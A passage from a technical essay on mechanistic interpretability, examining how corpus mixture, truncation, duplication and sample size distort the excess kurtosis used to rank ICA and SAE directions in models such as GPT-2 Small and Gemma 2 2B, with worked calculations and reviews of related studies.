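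Liu and Han used row normalization to make ICA run reliably. They cite earlier work showing that raw activations contain outlier coordinates and rare, extremely large values, which make the data very uneven across directions. They also note that many researchers who steer models already treat an activation's direction as the meaningful part. They ran ICA with FastICA, which adjusts its components in repeated passes. The strict version of its stopping rule accepts a layer only when every component has converged.

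With a million activations from each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, two layers passed the strict rule without normalization and eight passed with it. With 1,000 activations, normalization raised the count from two to nine, but with 100,000 the count was seven either way. Liu and Han also tried a looser rule that allows up to 5 percent of the components to remain unsettled. Under that rule, normalization raised the count from six layers to ten at a million activations.

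These results are about convergence, and Liu and Han did not test how the mixture of texts affects κ. They computed κ only on row-normalized activations, so their near-zero baseline for random directions does not show how high that baseline would be on raw activations. The baseline does make differences in the overall length of the activation vectors an unlikely explanation for the high κ of their ICA and SAE directions, because any remaining differences in length would have raised the κ of random directions too. Differences in mean or in direction-specific variance could still contribute.

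Normalization might also discard information. Aparin and Gaintseva trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven models. Probes trained on normalized activations did about as well as those trained on raw ones, and probes given only the activations' length did little better than chance, so normalization seems to lose little information about these concepts. The result does not extend to text types, and the differences Yoo and colleagues recorded suggest that length carries at least some information about language.

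### The precedent in natural images

Vision researchers had already encountered this problem with photographs. A filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels in a small patch, so its output corresponds to a projection. In the 1990s, researchers used ICA and related methods to search for filters with non-Gaussian outputs, and found filters that detect edges at particular orientations. These filters resembled neurons in the primary visual cortex, which many people took as evidence that both reflect the structure of natural scenes.

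Baddeley argued in 1996 that variation in contrast between regions of an image could be a simpler cause of the heavy tails. A filter whose weights sum to zero gives small outputs on a patch of clear sky and larger ones on foliage, whatever pattern it matches. Its outputs pooled over the image therefore form a scale mixture. Lyu and Simoncelli (2009) recount in *Nonlinear Extraction of Independent Components of Natural Images Using Radial Gaussianization* that even filters with random weights summing to zero have highly kurtotic outputs.

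Wainwright and Simoncelli (1999), in *Scale Mixtures of Gaussians and the Statistics of Natural Images*, modelled the outputs of neighbouring filters as a Gaussian vector multiplied by a hidden random number that reflects local image structure. The model reproduced the heavy tails of single filters and the way the spread of one output grows with the size of its neighbours. When they estimated the hidden multiplier and normalized by it, the outputs became approximately Gaussian. Row normalization does something similar to activations, using each row's length in place of the estimated multiplier.

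Lyu and Simoncelli used random directions to test how much of the non-Gaussianity came from a shared multiplier. They took blocks of 3 × 3 to 15 × 15 pixels from ten images and computed the kurtosis of many random projections. For comparison, they built one artificial data set with the same distribution in every direction and another with independent coordinates. Random projections of the independent set became more Gaussian as the blocks grew, but those of the real images stayed heavy-tailed, with an average kurtosis close to that of the first artificial set. The kurtosis of the real images varied slightly more from direction to direction than in that set, so a shared multiplier did not account for all of the non-Gaussianity.

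If the activations had been a pure scale mixture with equal means, ICA would still have returned components with high κ, but their directions would have been arbitrary. After whitening, such a mixture has the same distribution in every direction, so no rotation of the axes is better than any other.

Real images came fairly close to this case. In *Natural Image Coding in V1*, Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009) found that ICA removed only about 3 percent more redundancy from image patches than a random transformation that just decorrelated the pixels. A two-parameter model with the same distribution in every direction fitted the data better than the ICA model. ICA did find real, recognizable edge detectors, but they explained little of the non-Gaussianity. Even when a component has a clear interpretation and a high κ, the interpretation may not explain the κ.

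The same arithmetic applies to text, and random directions can again serve as a control. However, a single shared multiplier cannot be the main explanation in language models, because Liu and Han's ICA directions stayed far from Gaussian after row normalization. Switching from English to Turkish can also shift the mean projection, whereas changing the contrast of an image patch leaves the average output of a zero-sum filter at zero. A text corpus can therefore be both a location mixture and a scale mixture.

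A text type also may not stretch all directions equally. Schwartz, Sejnowski and Dayan describe a similar problem for images in *Assignment of Multiplicative Mixtures in Natural Images*, where a modeller has to work out which filter outputs share a multiplier. Row normalization assumes that all directions share one. Suppose a source makes up 10 percent of the corpus and has nine times the variance of the rest in a tenth of the dimensions, but the same variance in the others. Row normalization would lower κ in the stretched dimensions only from 5.3 to about 2.2, while the random-direction baseline would be close to zero.

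## Repeated boilerplate, templates and the number of independent documents

The mixture formulas describe whole distributions, but a measured κ comes from a sample. A million token positions carry less information than a million independent draws, because positions in one document share a context and the same licence header, navigation menu or legal clause appears in many documents. A few passages can therefore largely determine the measured κ, even in a sample of a million positions.

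### Positions, documents and effective sample size

Liu and Han sampled their million positions from Pile-10k, which has 10,000 documents, so each document supplied 100 positions on average. If one position in a news story is Turkish, the others almost certainly are too, so they add very little to an estimate of how common Turkish is.

Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people in each household. They correct for it with a quantity called the design effect. If every document supplies m of the n positions, the effective sample size is

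n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between two positions in the same document. For kurtosis, it is roughly the correlation between the fourth powers of their standardized projections. With a million positions, 100 per document, the effective sample size is about 500,000 at ρ = 0.01, 92,000 at ρ = 0.1 and 10,000 at ρ = 1.

The effective size therefore varies between directions in the same sample. For a direction that responds to the word "after", ρ is small because the word's occurrences are scattered over thousands of documents, while for one that responds to Turkish, ρ is close to 1. Suppose Turkish makes up 0.1 percent of the text and has a separation of 10, which gives a κ of 8.2. A corpus of 10,000 equally long documents would then contain about ten Turkish ones, but it could easily contain seven or thirteen by chance, and κ would range from about 6 to 10. If the million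 positions were independent, an equally likely chance deviation would only move κ to 8.0 or 8.4.

Repetition across documents reduces the effective size further. Later text cannot affect an activation, so if 50 source files open with the same licence header, their activations are identical, apart from rounding, until the files diverge. Each position in the header gives the same observation 50 times. A stock phrase in the middle of a court opinion follows different text each time, so its activations are similar but not identical. Machine-generated files can repeat a pattern hundreds of times within one document.

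How researchers cut up documents also affects κ. Liu and Han kept only the first 1,024 tokens of each, which preserves headers and drops the ends of long documents. Their annotators labeled several GPT-2 Small components "early document position". A direction that is on at the first ten positions of every document and off elsewhere has a κ of about 97 if all documents reach the 1,024-token limit. With a limit of 128 tokens, the same model and documents would give a κ of about 8.

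Some tokenizers also put a special start marker before every document. Nothing precedes the marker, so its activation is the same each time. Unless the researcher drops it, that one activation makes up about 0.1 percent of the activations in a corpus of 1,024-token documents. A direction with a large value on the marker and values near zero on all other tokens would have a κ of about 1,000.

### How far one passage can raise κ

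Suppose that a projection has the same value at every position in a sample except one. This is the on/off direction with p = 1/n, so

κ = n²/(n − 1) − 6 = n − 5 + 1/(n − 1)

If one of n positions has a deviating value and the rest are equal, the excess kurtosis κ is about n − 5 for large n, which is the maximum for any sample of n values. For a million positions, the maximum is 999,995. If r positions share the deviating value, κ is about n/r − 5.

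Real projections also vary at the other positions, which keeps κ far below the ceiling. The table gives κ for a direction pointing at one repeated activation, assuming that all other activations look like Gaussian noise after whitening and that the repeated one lies at a typical distance from the centre. In N dimensions that distance is about √N standard deviations, or 28 for GPT-2 Small and 48 for Gemma 2 2B.

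| Copies of the activation among a million positions | κ in GPT-2 Small (768 dimensions) | κ in Gemma 2 2B (2,304 dimensions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 51 |
| 100 | 51 | 350 |
| 1,000 | 190 | 480 |

A hundred copies of one activation can explain a κ in the hundreds, but a single noise point cannot. Pile-10k has at most 10.24 million positions after documents are cut at 1,024 tokens, so the sample includes roughly one in ten of them or more. At that rate, a header shared by 100 documents, or 1 percent of the corpus, would be enough to supply about ten copies of each of its activations.

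An unusual activation can also lie much further than √N from the mean. Row normalization gives all activations the same length, but whitening then stretches the directions along which they vary least. A single position about 133 standard deviations from the mean would produce a κ of 298 without any copies, and could put its direction at the top of a ranking.

The "after" component, whose κ is 298, does not seem to depend on a few passages. When Liu and Han tested it on new sentences, it scored −22.4 and −22.7 in two that contained "after", and −1.0 when they replaced "after" with "when" in one of them. ICA scores normally have a variance of 1, so these scores are in standard deviations. For κ to reach 298, scores of that size would have to occur at about one position in 850, or nearly 1,200 times in the sample, which is plausible for a common English word.

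Components that respond to longer strings deserve more suspicion. Liu and Han measured how much context a component needs by collecting examples that had the same sign as the strongest one and more than half its score, typically around 20 examples. If 15 of these came from copies of one template, both the label and the κ would rest on very few independent observations. This may have happened with the component that annotators labelled as a memorized code string.

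### What deduplication does to κ

Whether removing duplicates lowers κ depends on how common the template was in the original corpus.

Deduplication can lower or raise κ, depending on the template's share of the tokens before and after. For a template whose projections lie ten standard deviations from the rest, cutting the share from 0.1 to 0.01 percent lowers κ from about 8 to 1, but cutting it from 5 to 1 percent raises κ from about 10 to 23. At this separation κ peaks at a share of 0.9 percent, so deduplication raises κ when the share starts above the peak and does not fall far below it. In a narrow collection, such as filings that all use one form, a template could fill a quarter of the text, and cutting it to 1 percent would move its direction from near the bottom of the ranking towards the top.

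Deduplication also affects directions unrelated to the duplicates. If it removes a fifth of all tokens, every source it leaves untouched grows by a quarter as a share of the corpus. With the same separation of 10, κ rises from 8.2 to 9.8 for a source that grows from 0.1 to 0.125 percent of the corpus, but falls from 19.7 to 17.6 for one that grows from 2 to 2.5 percent.

Deduplication that compares whole documents keeps two different programs published under the same licence, including both copies of the licence header. A corpus can therefore have no duplicate documents and still produce many identical activations. Researchers can count these by looking for rows of the activation matrix that match up to rounding. This count is more useful here than a general duplication rate for web text because it covers the positions used to compute κ. It misses near-copies, such as the activations of a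 repeated footer, which vary slightly with the preceding text.

Whether a lower κ is more accurate depends on the aim. To describe the model on text as people encounter it, including its repetition, we should count every copy of a passage. We should count a repeated passage only once if we want to find out whether a direction responds to many different passages.

### Directions that exist only in the sample

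Copies can distort the κ of any direction, even one that a researcher chose before seeing the sample. Searching for a direction adds another problem, because the direction is then chosen to fit the sample. This second problem affects the ICA results most, because Liu and Han measured κ on the same million activations they had used to fit the ICA directions.

Even pure Gaussian noise has non-Gaussian projections unless observations vastly outnumber dimensions. In *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018) studied what happens as the number of dimensions N and the number of independent observations n both grow. If N/n approaches a positive constant, projections of the noise can take only some non-Gaussian shapes. If N/n grows without limit, then for any distribution there is a direction along which the projected noise approximates it. Bickel and colleagues warn that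 when dimensions far outnumber observations, changing the measure of non-Gaussianity does not guard against finding such projections in noise, but restricting the search to directions that combine only a few of the original variables does.

This result has exact versions for finite samples. According to Radojicic, Nordhausen and Virta (2021), in *Kurtosis-based projection pursuit for matrix-valued data*, Pires and Branco showed in 2019 that when N is at least n − 1, any chosen two-dimensional arrangement of the points matches some projection of the data, up to stretching and shifting. Grozavescu and Girolami (2026), in *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit*, proved that when n is even, noise with n − 1 or more dimensions contains a direction with a measured κ of exactly −2, although its true κ is zero. Taking one Gemma 2 2B activation from each of 2,000 documents would give 2,000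 observations in 2,304 dimensions, which meets the dimension requirement of both results.

A million positions would provide 434 observations for every dimension of Gemma 2 2B if they were all independent, but 4.3 if only the 10,000 documents counted. Montanari and Zhou (2022) proved in *High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit* that the largest possible distance between a projection of Gaussian noise and a true Gaussian approaches √(N/n), where N is the number of dimensions and n is the number of independent observations. Their measure is the 2-Wasserstein distance, the root-mean-square amount the projected values would have to move to become Gaussian. For Gemma 2 2B, the limit is 0.048 standard deviations with a million independent observations and 0.48 with 10,000.

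For most directions, the effective number lies between these extremes. It is closer to the number of documents for directions that reflect properties of the whole text, and closer to the number of positions for those that reflect properties of individual words. Positions in the same document are partly dependent because they share a topic, a language and a format, though their tokens and preceding text differ. If several documents are duplicates, the effective number can fall below 10,000.

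Results on the overall shape of projections are fairly reassuring for samples of this size. Mukherjee, Mukherjee and Ghoshdastidar (2023), in *Wasserstein Projection Pursuit of Non-Gaussian Signals*, studied data that contain a real non-Gaussian signal. If N/n is small enough and the tails are not too heavy, the measured distance from a Gaussian is close to the true distance in every direction at once. Bartl and Mendelson (2026), in *On the structure of marginals in high dimensions*, compared each projected value with the value expected at its rank. In the worst direction, the average gap is of order √(N/n), apart from a logarithmic term. They showed that this bound is essentially the best possible and that similar bounds hold for many non-Gaussian distributions.

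Estimating kurtosis takes much more data than estimating overall shape. Vershynin (2011), in *Approximating the moments of marginals of high-dimensional distributions*, studied how many independent observations are needed to estimate a moment accurately in all directions at once. For the fourth moment, the number is of order N², where N is the dimension of the activations. Ignoring an unknown constant, that is about 590,000 for GPT-2 Small and 5.3 million for Gemma 2 2B, so even a million independent positions may be too few for Gemma. As in the table of copies, the reason is that a direction can point at a single observation. The fourth power of that observation's projection is then about N², which is negligible in an average over n observations only if n is much larger than N².

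The same table also covers the case in which each document counts as only one sample. If a million positions consisted of 10,000 different activations, each repeated 100 times, a direction aimed at any one of them would have a κ of about 350 in Gemma 2 2B and 51 in GPT-2 Small, even if those activations were pure noise. Real documents vary internally, so this is a worst case, but it shows how much the noise level depends on the effective sample size.

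### Whether a search finds them, and how to tell

A misleading direction matters only if the search finds it. *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* distinguishes the projections that exist in Gaussian noise from those that efficient methods can find. It identifies exactly which distributions a broad class of algorithms, including many gradient-based ones, can find when n and N grow in proportion. Some others may exist but be too hard to find.

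ICA's usual objective gives some protection against single outliers. Liu and Han used the log-cosh function, which grows roughly in proportion to distance. For a point 48 standard deviations out, log-cosh is about 47, whereas the fourth power is 5.3 million. However, Särelä and Vigário (2003) warned in *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA* that ICA methods of this kind produce spike-like components when samples are too few or the data are noisy. They considered the problem worse for signals with a 1/f power spectrum, in which slow changes dominate. Language-model activations may have a similar weakness because topic and language change slowly within a document, but this is an analogy and has not been measured here. Sorting by κ puts any spike-like components that ICA returns near the top.

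Convergence is not evidence that a component is real. With row normalization, about as many GPT-2 Small layers met Liu and Han's strict stopping rule at 1,000 activations as at a million. Yet 1,000 activations is only 1.3 per dimension, so few that noise can contain clearly non-Gaussian projections.

Another option is to limit the influence of extreme values. Vershynin showed that discarding unusually long observations removes the need to assume that none exist. Grozavescu and Girolami proved an error bound for κ that contains a term of order N²/n, apart from logarithms. They also proved that clipping the projections replaces this term with one of order N/n. But with a million observations and a scale of 1, they clip at about 10.5 standard deviations, and genuine features can lie further out. If "after" has a score of 22.5 wherever it occurs, clipping would reduce its κ from 298 to about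 50.

Researchers can also fit the directions on one part of the sample and compute κ on the rest. Grozavescu and Girolami tested this in simulations of a search for low κ, where the true direction separated two equal groups. When they added dimensions that carried no information about the groups, the search chose directions nearly at right angles to the true one. The κ of these directions was close to zero on new data, which showed that the search had failed. With 800 validation points, noise could still make a false direction look better than the true one. Validation ranked the two correctly when the number of points rose to 12,800, but this did not help because the search had never found the true direction.

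When the search is for high κ, a direction aimed at a chance outlier would fail the same check, but one aimed at a template might pass because copies of the template can land in both parts of the split. The split therefore has to be by document, with duplicates kept in the same part.

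## How changing the evaluation corpus changes the ranking

Researchers who use kurtosis to find features usually rank the directions by κ and inspect the highest first, so the order matters more to them than any single value of κ. Changing the proportions of the sources in the corpus can completely reverse that order, even with the same model and directions.

### A complete reversal

Suppose a researcher ranks three directions by κ. The code direction has a separation of 10 between code and all other text, and the non-English direction has a separation of 10 between non-English text and all other text. The word direction responds to a common word, and its projections have the same distribution in every source, with a κ of 10, so its κ is 10 in any corpus. The location-mixture formula gives κ for the other two directions.

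| Evaluation corpus | κ of code direction | κ of non-English direction | κ of word direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% code, 1% non-English | 4.1 | 23.5 | 10 |
| 1% code, 10% non-English | 23.5 | 4.1 | 10 |
| 25% code, 25% non-English | −0.6 | −0.6 | 10 |
| 0.1% code, 0.1% non-English | 8.2 | 8.2 | 10 |

Swapping the shares of code and non-English text reverses the ranking. The word direction ranks first when both sources are very common or both are very rare. At this separation, a source's direction outranks the word direction only if the source makes up between about 0.13 and 5.1 percent of the corpus.

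The word direction is idealized, because word frequencies also differ between sources. "After" is common in prose and rare in code. Suppose a word shifts the projection by 20 standard deviations and occurs at 0.1 percent of positions. Then κ is 81. If code that never uses the word replaces half of the corpus, the word's frequency falls to 0.05 percent and κ falls to 55. This is a large drop, but the direction still has a heavy tail, whereas a direction that separates a whole source can lose its tail entirely.

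How much a real ranking would change depends on how many directions are of each kind. Annotators working with Liu and Han labelled 150 randomly chosen ICA components, 50 from each model. They classed 87 as responding mainly to a word or short phrase, and 25 as responding to genre, distant context, position in the document or some more complex condition. If these proportions are typical, changing the corpus would probably move a minority of components a long way and many others by less. This is a guess from the labels, since some words and phrases appear almost entirely in one source. Scientific citations, for example, come mostly from papers.

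The calculation also keeps the directions fixed. A researcher who refits ICA on each corpus would get different directions as well as different values of κ, because both the whitening and the search use the corpus.

### Source shares in the Pile

In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) list the corpus's 22 sources and each one's share in bytes. They repeated the sources they considered better, so one pass over the corpus includes English Wikipedia three times and GitHub once. The table uses the shares after this weighting. For a source with share p, the ceiling is 1/(p(1−p)) − 6, the value κ approaches when a direction separates that source perfectly from all other text.

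| Source | Share of bytes | Ceiling on κ | κ at δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub (code) | 7.59% | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| FreeLaw (US court opinions) | 6.12% | 11.4 | 8.3 |
| DeepMind Mathematics (exercises) | 1.24% | 76 | 22.9 |
| EuroParl (European Parliament proceedings) | 0.73% | 132 | 23.3 |

A direction that only separates GitHub from the rest of the Pile cannot have a κ above 8.3, however cleanly it separates them. The corresponding limit for EuroParl is 16 times as high. These limits depend on how much of each source the Pile's creators chose to include, not on how well a model represents code or parliamentary debate.

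The ceiling assumes that projections within each source are Gaussian, so a direction that responds to only part of a source can exceed it. Liu and Han's annotators tentatively labelled one component, which has a κ of 184, as a memorized code string. Under the model, a κ that high requires the component to respond to at most about 0.5 percent of the corpus, so it cannot be a general code detector.

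The source names are also only a rough guide to their contents. Stack Exchange includes programming questions, and a good deal of mathematics is in the research papers rather than in DeepMind's exercises. EuroParl covers 21 languages. If the languages had equal shares, a direction that responded to only one would have a κ of 3.2 at a separation of 10, compared with 23.3 for a direction that responded to all 21. Turkish is not an official language of the European Parliament, so the text behind the Turkish component in Gemma 2 2B probably came from elsewhere. Gao and colleagues mention two other multilingual sources, the web pages of OpenWebText2 and the YouTube subtitles.

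### Pile-10k, truncation and sampling

The million positions that Liu and Han used had different shares from these. They came from Pile-10k, which its uploader, NeelNanda, describes in *pile-10k* as the first 10,000 elements of the Pile. Each element is a document, and the average document length varies by source, from 1.11 KiB (about 1,137 bytes) for Wikipedia to 5.3 KiB for GitHub, 69 KiB for EuroParl and 538 KiB for Books3, a collection of pirated books. Dividing each source's size by its average document length gives its number of documents, and from that its share of all documents. Books3 supplies 12 percent of the Pile's bytes but only 0.13 percent of its documents, while Wikipedia supplies 1.5 percent of the bytes and 8.1 percent of the documents.

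Cutting each document at 1,024 tokens brings each source's share of token positions closer to its share of documents. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-2's tokenizer produces 0.293 tokens per byte across the Pile, so 1,024 tokens correspond to about 3.4 KiB of text. A typical EuroParl document therefore loses 95 percent of its text, while a typical Wikipedia article loses none.

The next table gives estimated shares after truncation, assuming every document has the average length for its source. It also gives the shares from sampling an equal number of positions from every document. Both κ columns are for a separation of 10.

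| Source | Share of positions after truncation | κ | Share with equal sampling from documents | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 10.6% | 3.7 | 8.5% | 5.4 |
| FreeLaw | 3.0% | 15.7 | 2.4% | 18.0 |
| DeepMind Mathematics | 1.1% | 23.2 | 0.91% | 23.6 |
| EuroParl | 0.08% | 6.7 | 0.06% | 5.5 |

Truncation alone changes the ranking of these directions. EuroParl's direction ranks first of the four on the full text and third after truncation, because EuroParl's share of the text falls from near the share at which the formula peaks to far below it. The direction's ceiling rises from 132 to about 1,280 after truncation, so the ceiling can be a very poor guide to κ for a rare source. The κ of the direction for court opinions nearly doubles. For a direction that separates books from everything else, κ would rise from 2.9 to about 12, as books fall from 12 percent of the text to less than 0.2 percent.

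These estimates are rough. Many GitHub files are probably shorter than 3.4 KiB even though the average file is longer, so truncation probably raises code's share by less than the table suggests. Tokens per byte also vary between sources, but this matters less for sources with long documents, since each long document contributes exactly 1,024 positions regardless of the rate.

Pile-10k is small enough that chance also affects the measured κ. If its documents are a random draw from the weighted Pile, the expected number from EuroParl is about six. The actual number could easily be four or nine, which would put the κ of EuroParl's direction at about 4.5 or 9. The expected number of Ubuntu chat logs is just under one, and there is a 39 percent chance that the sample contains none. A single log of average length would supply nearly 1 percent of the untruncated text, enough for a κ of about 23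 at a separation of 10. Without that log, the direction would have no tail from chat text.

Sampling positions uniformly gives long documents more weight, up to the truncation limit, than sampling equally from each document does. After truncation, the two methods differ mainly for sources with very short documents, such as PubMed abstracts, which make up about 7 percent of the truncated positions and 14 percent of the documents. The choice of method depends on the research question. A researcher interested in the text a model processes would sample by position, and one interested in how many documents contain a feature would sample by document. The κ values from the two methods are not comparable.

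### Filtered web text and balanced corpora

Many researchers use web text instead of the Pile. *From Attention to Activation* (2024), for example, reports hidden-state kurtosis on C4, a filtered collection of English web pages. Filtering makes code and non-English text rare but may not remove all of it. If a filter leaves 0.1 percent code and 0.01 percent non-English text, then at a separation of 10 the code direction has a κ of 8.2 and the non-English direction has a κ of 1.0. The second value is small enough to miss, even though the model may distinguish the languages well.

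Chen and colleagues took the opposite approach when they measured maximum activations in open models, filling fixed quotas with samples from RedPajama, a large public training collection. Of their 5,000 target samples, 850 came from each of four categories: code; mathematics or science; English web pages; and reference works, books, or questions and answers. Another 400 were Chinese, 300 were in other languages, and the remaining 900 were English or mixed web text. They allowed 93 percent of the samples to be up to 4,096 tokens long, so each category's share of samples is close to its share of tokens.

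Code therefore makes up 17 percent of this corpus, and a code direction with a separation of 10 would have a κ of 0.9. Text in languages other than English makes up 14 percent, so a direction for it with the same separation would have a κ of 2.0. A direction for Chinese alone would have a κ of 5.9. If code and scientific text projected to the same high value, their combined share of 34 percent would give a κ of −1.4.

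The code direction would have a κ of 23.5 on a corpus with 1 percent code, but it would rank below the word direction with a κ of 10 on both the filtered and the balanced corpus. A researcher who compared only those two corpora might wrongly conclude that the code direction has a low κ everywhere.

A balanced corpus suits Chen and colleagues' purpose because adding a wider range of text can never lower a measured maximum, only bring it closer to the model's true limit. Kurtosis can fall when text is added, and balancing the sources lowers it for the directions that separate them. Chen and colleagues checked how stable their maxima were by drawing five subsamples of 1,000 texts and five of 2,000 for each of four models. The maxima varied by about 10 percent at most between repeats. All of the subsamples had the same proportions as the full corpus, so the check measures sampling noise and not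 the effect of a different mixture.

### Measurements close to the question

No study seems to have ranked the same activation directions by κ on two corpora, so the reversals above are calculated rather than measured. Several similar experiments show whether the conditions assumed in the calculations occur in real models.

The oldest of these studies, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), compared which sentences activated single directions in different corpora. The researchers ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, an early Google language model, using four datasets: questions from Quora, passages from a Wikipedia question-answering set, a random subset of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the final-layer activation at a special marker that BERT places at the start. For each of a set of neurons (single entries of the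 activation) and random directions, they then collected the ten sentences with the largest projections in each dataset.

One neuron seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs in the Quora data. In the question-answering passages, the sentences that activated it most described dated historical events, and in the novels they described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. This was not unusual, as each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets of top sentences from neurons, 82 percent of those from random directions, and 14 percent of randomly chosen sets.

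Bolukbasi and colleagues traced this partly to the datasets' positions in activation space. A linear classifier easily told most of the datasets apart, so some directions do separate sources, as a location mixture requires. But high accuracy is weak evidence of a large separation, so two kinds of text can be easy to tell apart and still contribute little to a ranking by κ. For two equally common Gaussian sources, a separation of only 4.1 is enough for a classifier to be right 98 percent of the time, but that separation cannot produce a κ above 3.1, whatever share of the corpus each source makes up.

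They also tested whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily along a neuron's direction. It did for 27 percent of neuron–word pairs in the novels and 23 percent in the question-answering passages, but for only 7.4 percent in both. If the results in the two datasets were unrelated, about 6 percent of pairs would show a steady trend in both by chance. Among the pairs that did, the frequency changed the same way in both datasets about four times as often as it changed in opposite ways, so some of the structure carries over from one corpus to the other.

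Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that the sentences at the extremes of a direction can change completely with the corpus. These sentences contribute most to κ, but the study did not measure kurtosis. A direction's κ could stay the same while its extreme sentences changed from songs to battles, so a change in the subject of those sentences does not imply a change in the direction's rank.

### Kurtosis within narrow datasets

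In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) measured the kurtosis of individual neurons' values in Llama-3.2-3B on five labelled datasets. They grouped the texts by class, such as positive and negative film reviews or sports and business news, computed each neuron's kurtosis within each class, and averaged over neurons. The averages below are on the scale where a Gaussian scores 3.

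| Dataset | Average kurtosis within a class | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages labelled by emotion | 3.16 | 0.16 |
| News articles labelled by topic | 3.41 | 0.41 |
| Film-review sentences labelled by sentiment | 3.59 | 0.59 |
| Full film reviews labelled by sentiment | 3.93 | 0.93 |
| Encyclopedia articles in 14 categories | 3.99 | 0.99 |

Within one narrow kind of text, the average neuron is nearly Gaussian. Haider and colleagues also found that for neurons strongly associated with particular classes, the activations for each class had different means and overlapped little. The location-mixture model assumes near-Gaussian sources with different means, so these findings are the best direct support for using it on real activations.

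These averages do not show that kurtosis falls when the corpus is narrow, because Haider and colleagues did not compute it for the same neurons on a broad corpus. Comparing them with Liu and Han's values in the tens and hundreds is particularly misleading, because Liu and Han used ICA to search for those directions. Most neurons look nearly Gaussian on broad text as well, since Gurnee and colleagues found a kurtosis near 3 for typical neurons over the Pile's test set.

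The average can also be low even when a few neurons have heavy tails. If one neuron in 25 had an excess kurtosis of 23.5 and the others had none, the average would be 0.94, about the same as for the full film reviews. Haider and colleagues also use a test that counts a neuron as practically normal if its cumulative distribution never differs from a Gaussian's by more than 10 percentage points. Between 91 and 100 percent of neurons passed. But this test is insensitive to tails. A location mixture with a 1 percent share and a separation of 10 differs from a Gaussian by at most 9.5 points, so it would pass despite a κ of 23.5.

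### Rankings on more than one corpus

*CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) is the closest published work to a ranking by kurtosis on two corpora. It studies the neurons of LLaMA2-7B in English, Chinese and Vietnamese. For each text, Le and Li estimated each neuron's relevance, meaning how much it contributed to the model's output. They computed the kurtosis of each neuron's relevance separately in each language and normalized it within each layer. For each language, they found a clear group of neurons whose normalized kurtosis was high in that language and low in the others.

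This suggests that a ranking by kurtosis can depend heavily on the language of the text. However, relevance differs from activation, since a neuron can be strongly active without contributing much to the output. Le and Li also used one value per text rather than one per token position, and they give no figures for how much the rankings in different languages overlap. Kurtosis is noisy enough that some neurons would score high on one sample and low on another even if both were in English.

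Le and Li switched off the selected neurons to test whether they mattered. Accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test fell from 37 to 22 percent without the Vietnamese neurons, while switching off the same number of random neurons lowered it by about 1 point. Accuracy on a Chinese exam fell from 34.7 to 33.1 percent without the Chinese neurons, but it fell further, to 31.7 percent, without random ones. High kurtosis in one language sometimes identifies neurons that the model needs for that language, but not reliably.

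van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compared rankings across four corpora, using interpretability scores instead of kurtosis. They took about 250 SAE features each from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. One language model explained each feature from text that activated it, and scoring then tested the explanation on other text. They repeated this on the Pile, C4, Wikipedia and GitHub code. The ten best features on the Pile and the ten best on C4 overlapped less than two random sets of ten would, with 0.68 times the chance overlap in both models.

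Van der Ben and colleagues also repeated the procedure on different random examples from the same corpus. For three of their four scores, the top features again overlapped about as much as chance, or less, so most of the instability could be noise in the scoring rather than an effect of the corpus. The overlaps also rest on very few features, since two random sets of ten out of 250 share only 0.4 features on average. An experiment on κ would have the same problem, and a difference between two corpora would be weak evidence of a corpus effect unless it exceeded the difference between two samples of one corpus.

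They found that 258 of 300 candidate features in Pythia-160M were active at least once in the Pile sample, but only 215 were in the Wikipedia sample. These counts do not depend on the scores. A feature that is never active in a sample cannot give its direction a heavy tail in that sample, though other features may.

Some comparisons across corpora give stable results. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) paired the SAE features of two Pythia models by how strongly their activations correlated over a corpus. The similarity scores were about the same on 40,000 tokens each of RedPajama and OpenWebText, though usually slightly higher on OpenWebText. These scores summarize whole sets of features, so they can stay constant while the ranking of individual features changes. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that average scores varied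 little between corpora, although the top ten kept changing.

### The same content in another language

Changing the language of a corpus can change κ in two ways. It changes the share of text in each language, which changes κ for the directions that identify languages. It may also change how often a direction for some topic is active, even if the new text means the same as the old.

Directions that identify a language seem to depend mostly on which tokens appear. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) compared language-associated features on ordinary text and on the same text with the words shuffled. It selected largely the same features in both cases, with nearly the same probability. Features that respond to a language's tokens in any order should be active throughout text in that language, so their share p would be close to the language's share of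 the corpus. Their κ would therefore be especially sensitive to the mix of languages in the corpus.

Directions for content behave differently. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, with paraphrases of each. Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic, and software can convert exactly between them, so Karne could change the script without changing the words. Karne recorded which SAE features of Gemma-3-27B were active at the last token of each sentence. The overlap between two texts was the number of features active for both divided by the number active for either.

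Serbian sentences written in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets had an average feature overlap of 0.73. An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase had an overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. Many features therefore respond to meaning in more than one language, so replacing English text with a Russian translation should preserve part of their contribution to κ.

Karne then selected features that were active for both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose automatically generated labels described content. These features were absent from the Serbian version of the sentence up to four times as often as from an English paraphrase. They were also absent from the Serbian version in Cyrillic up to 1.35 times as often as from the same words in Latin script. The labels did not reflect these differences. Karne suggests that the labels describe how a feature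 behaves in the languages and scripts that the model saw most in training.

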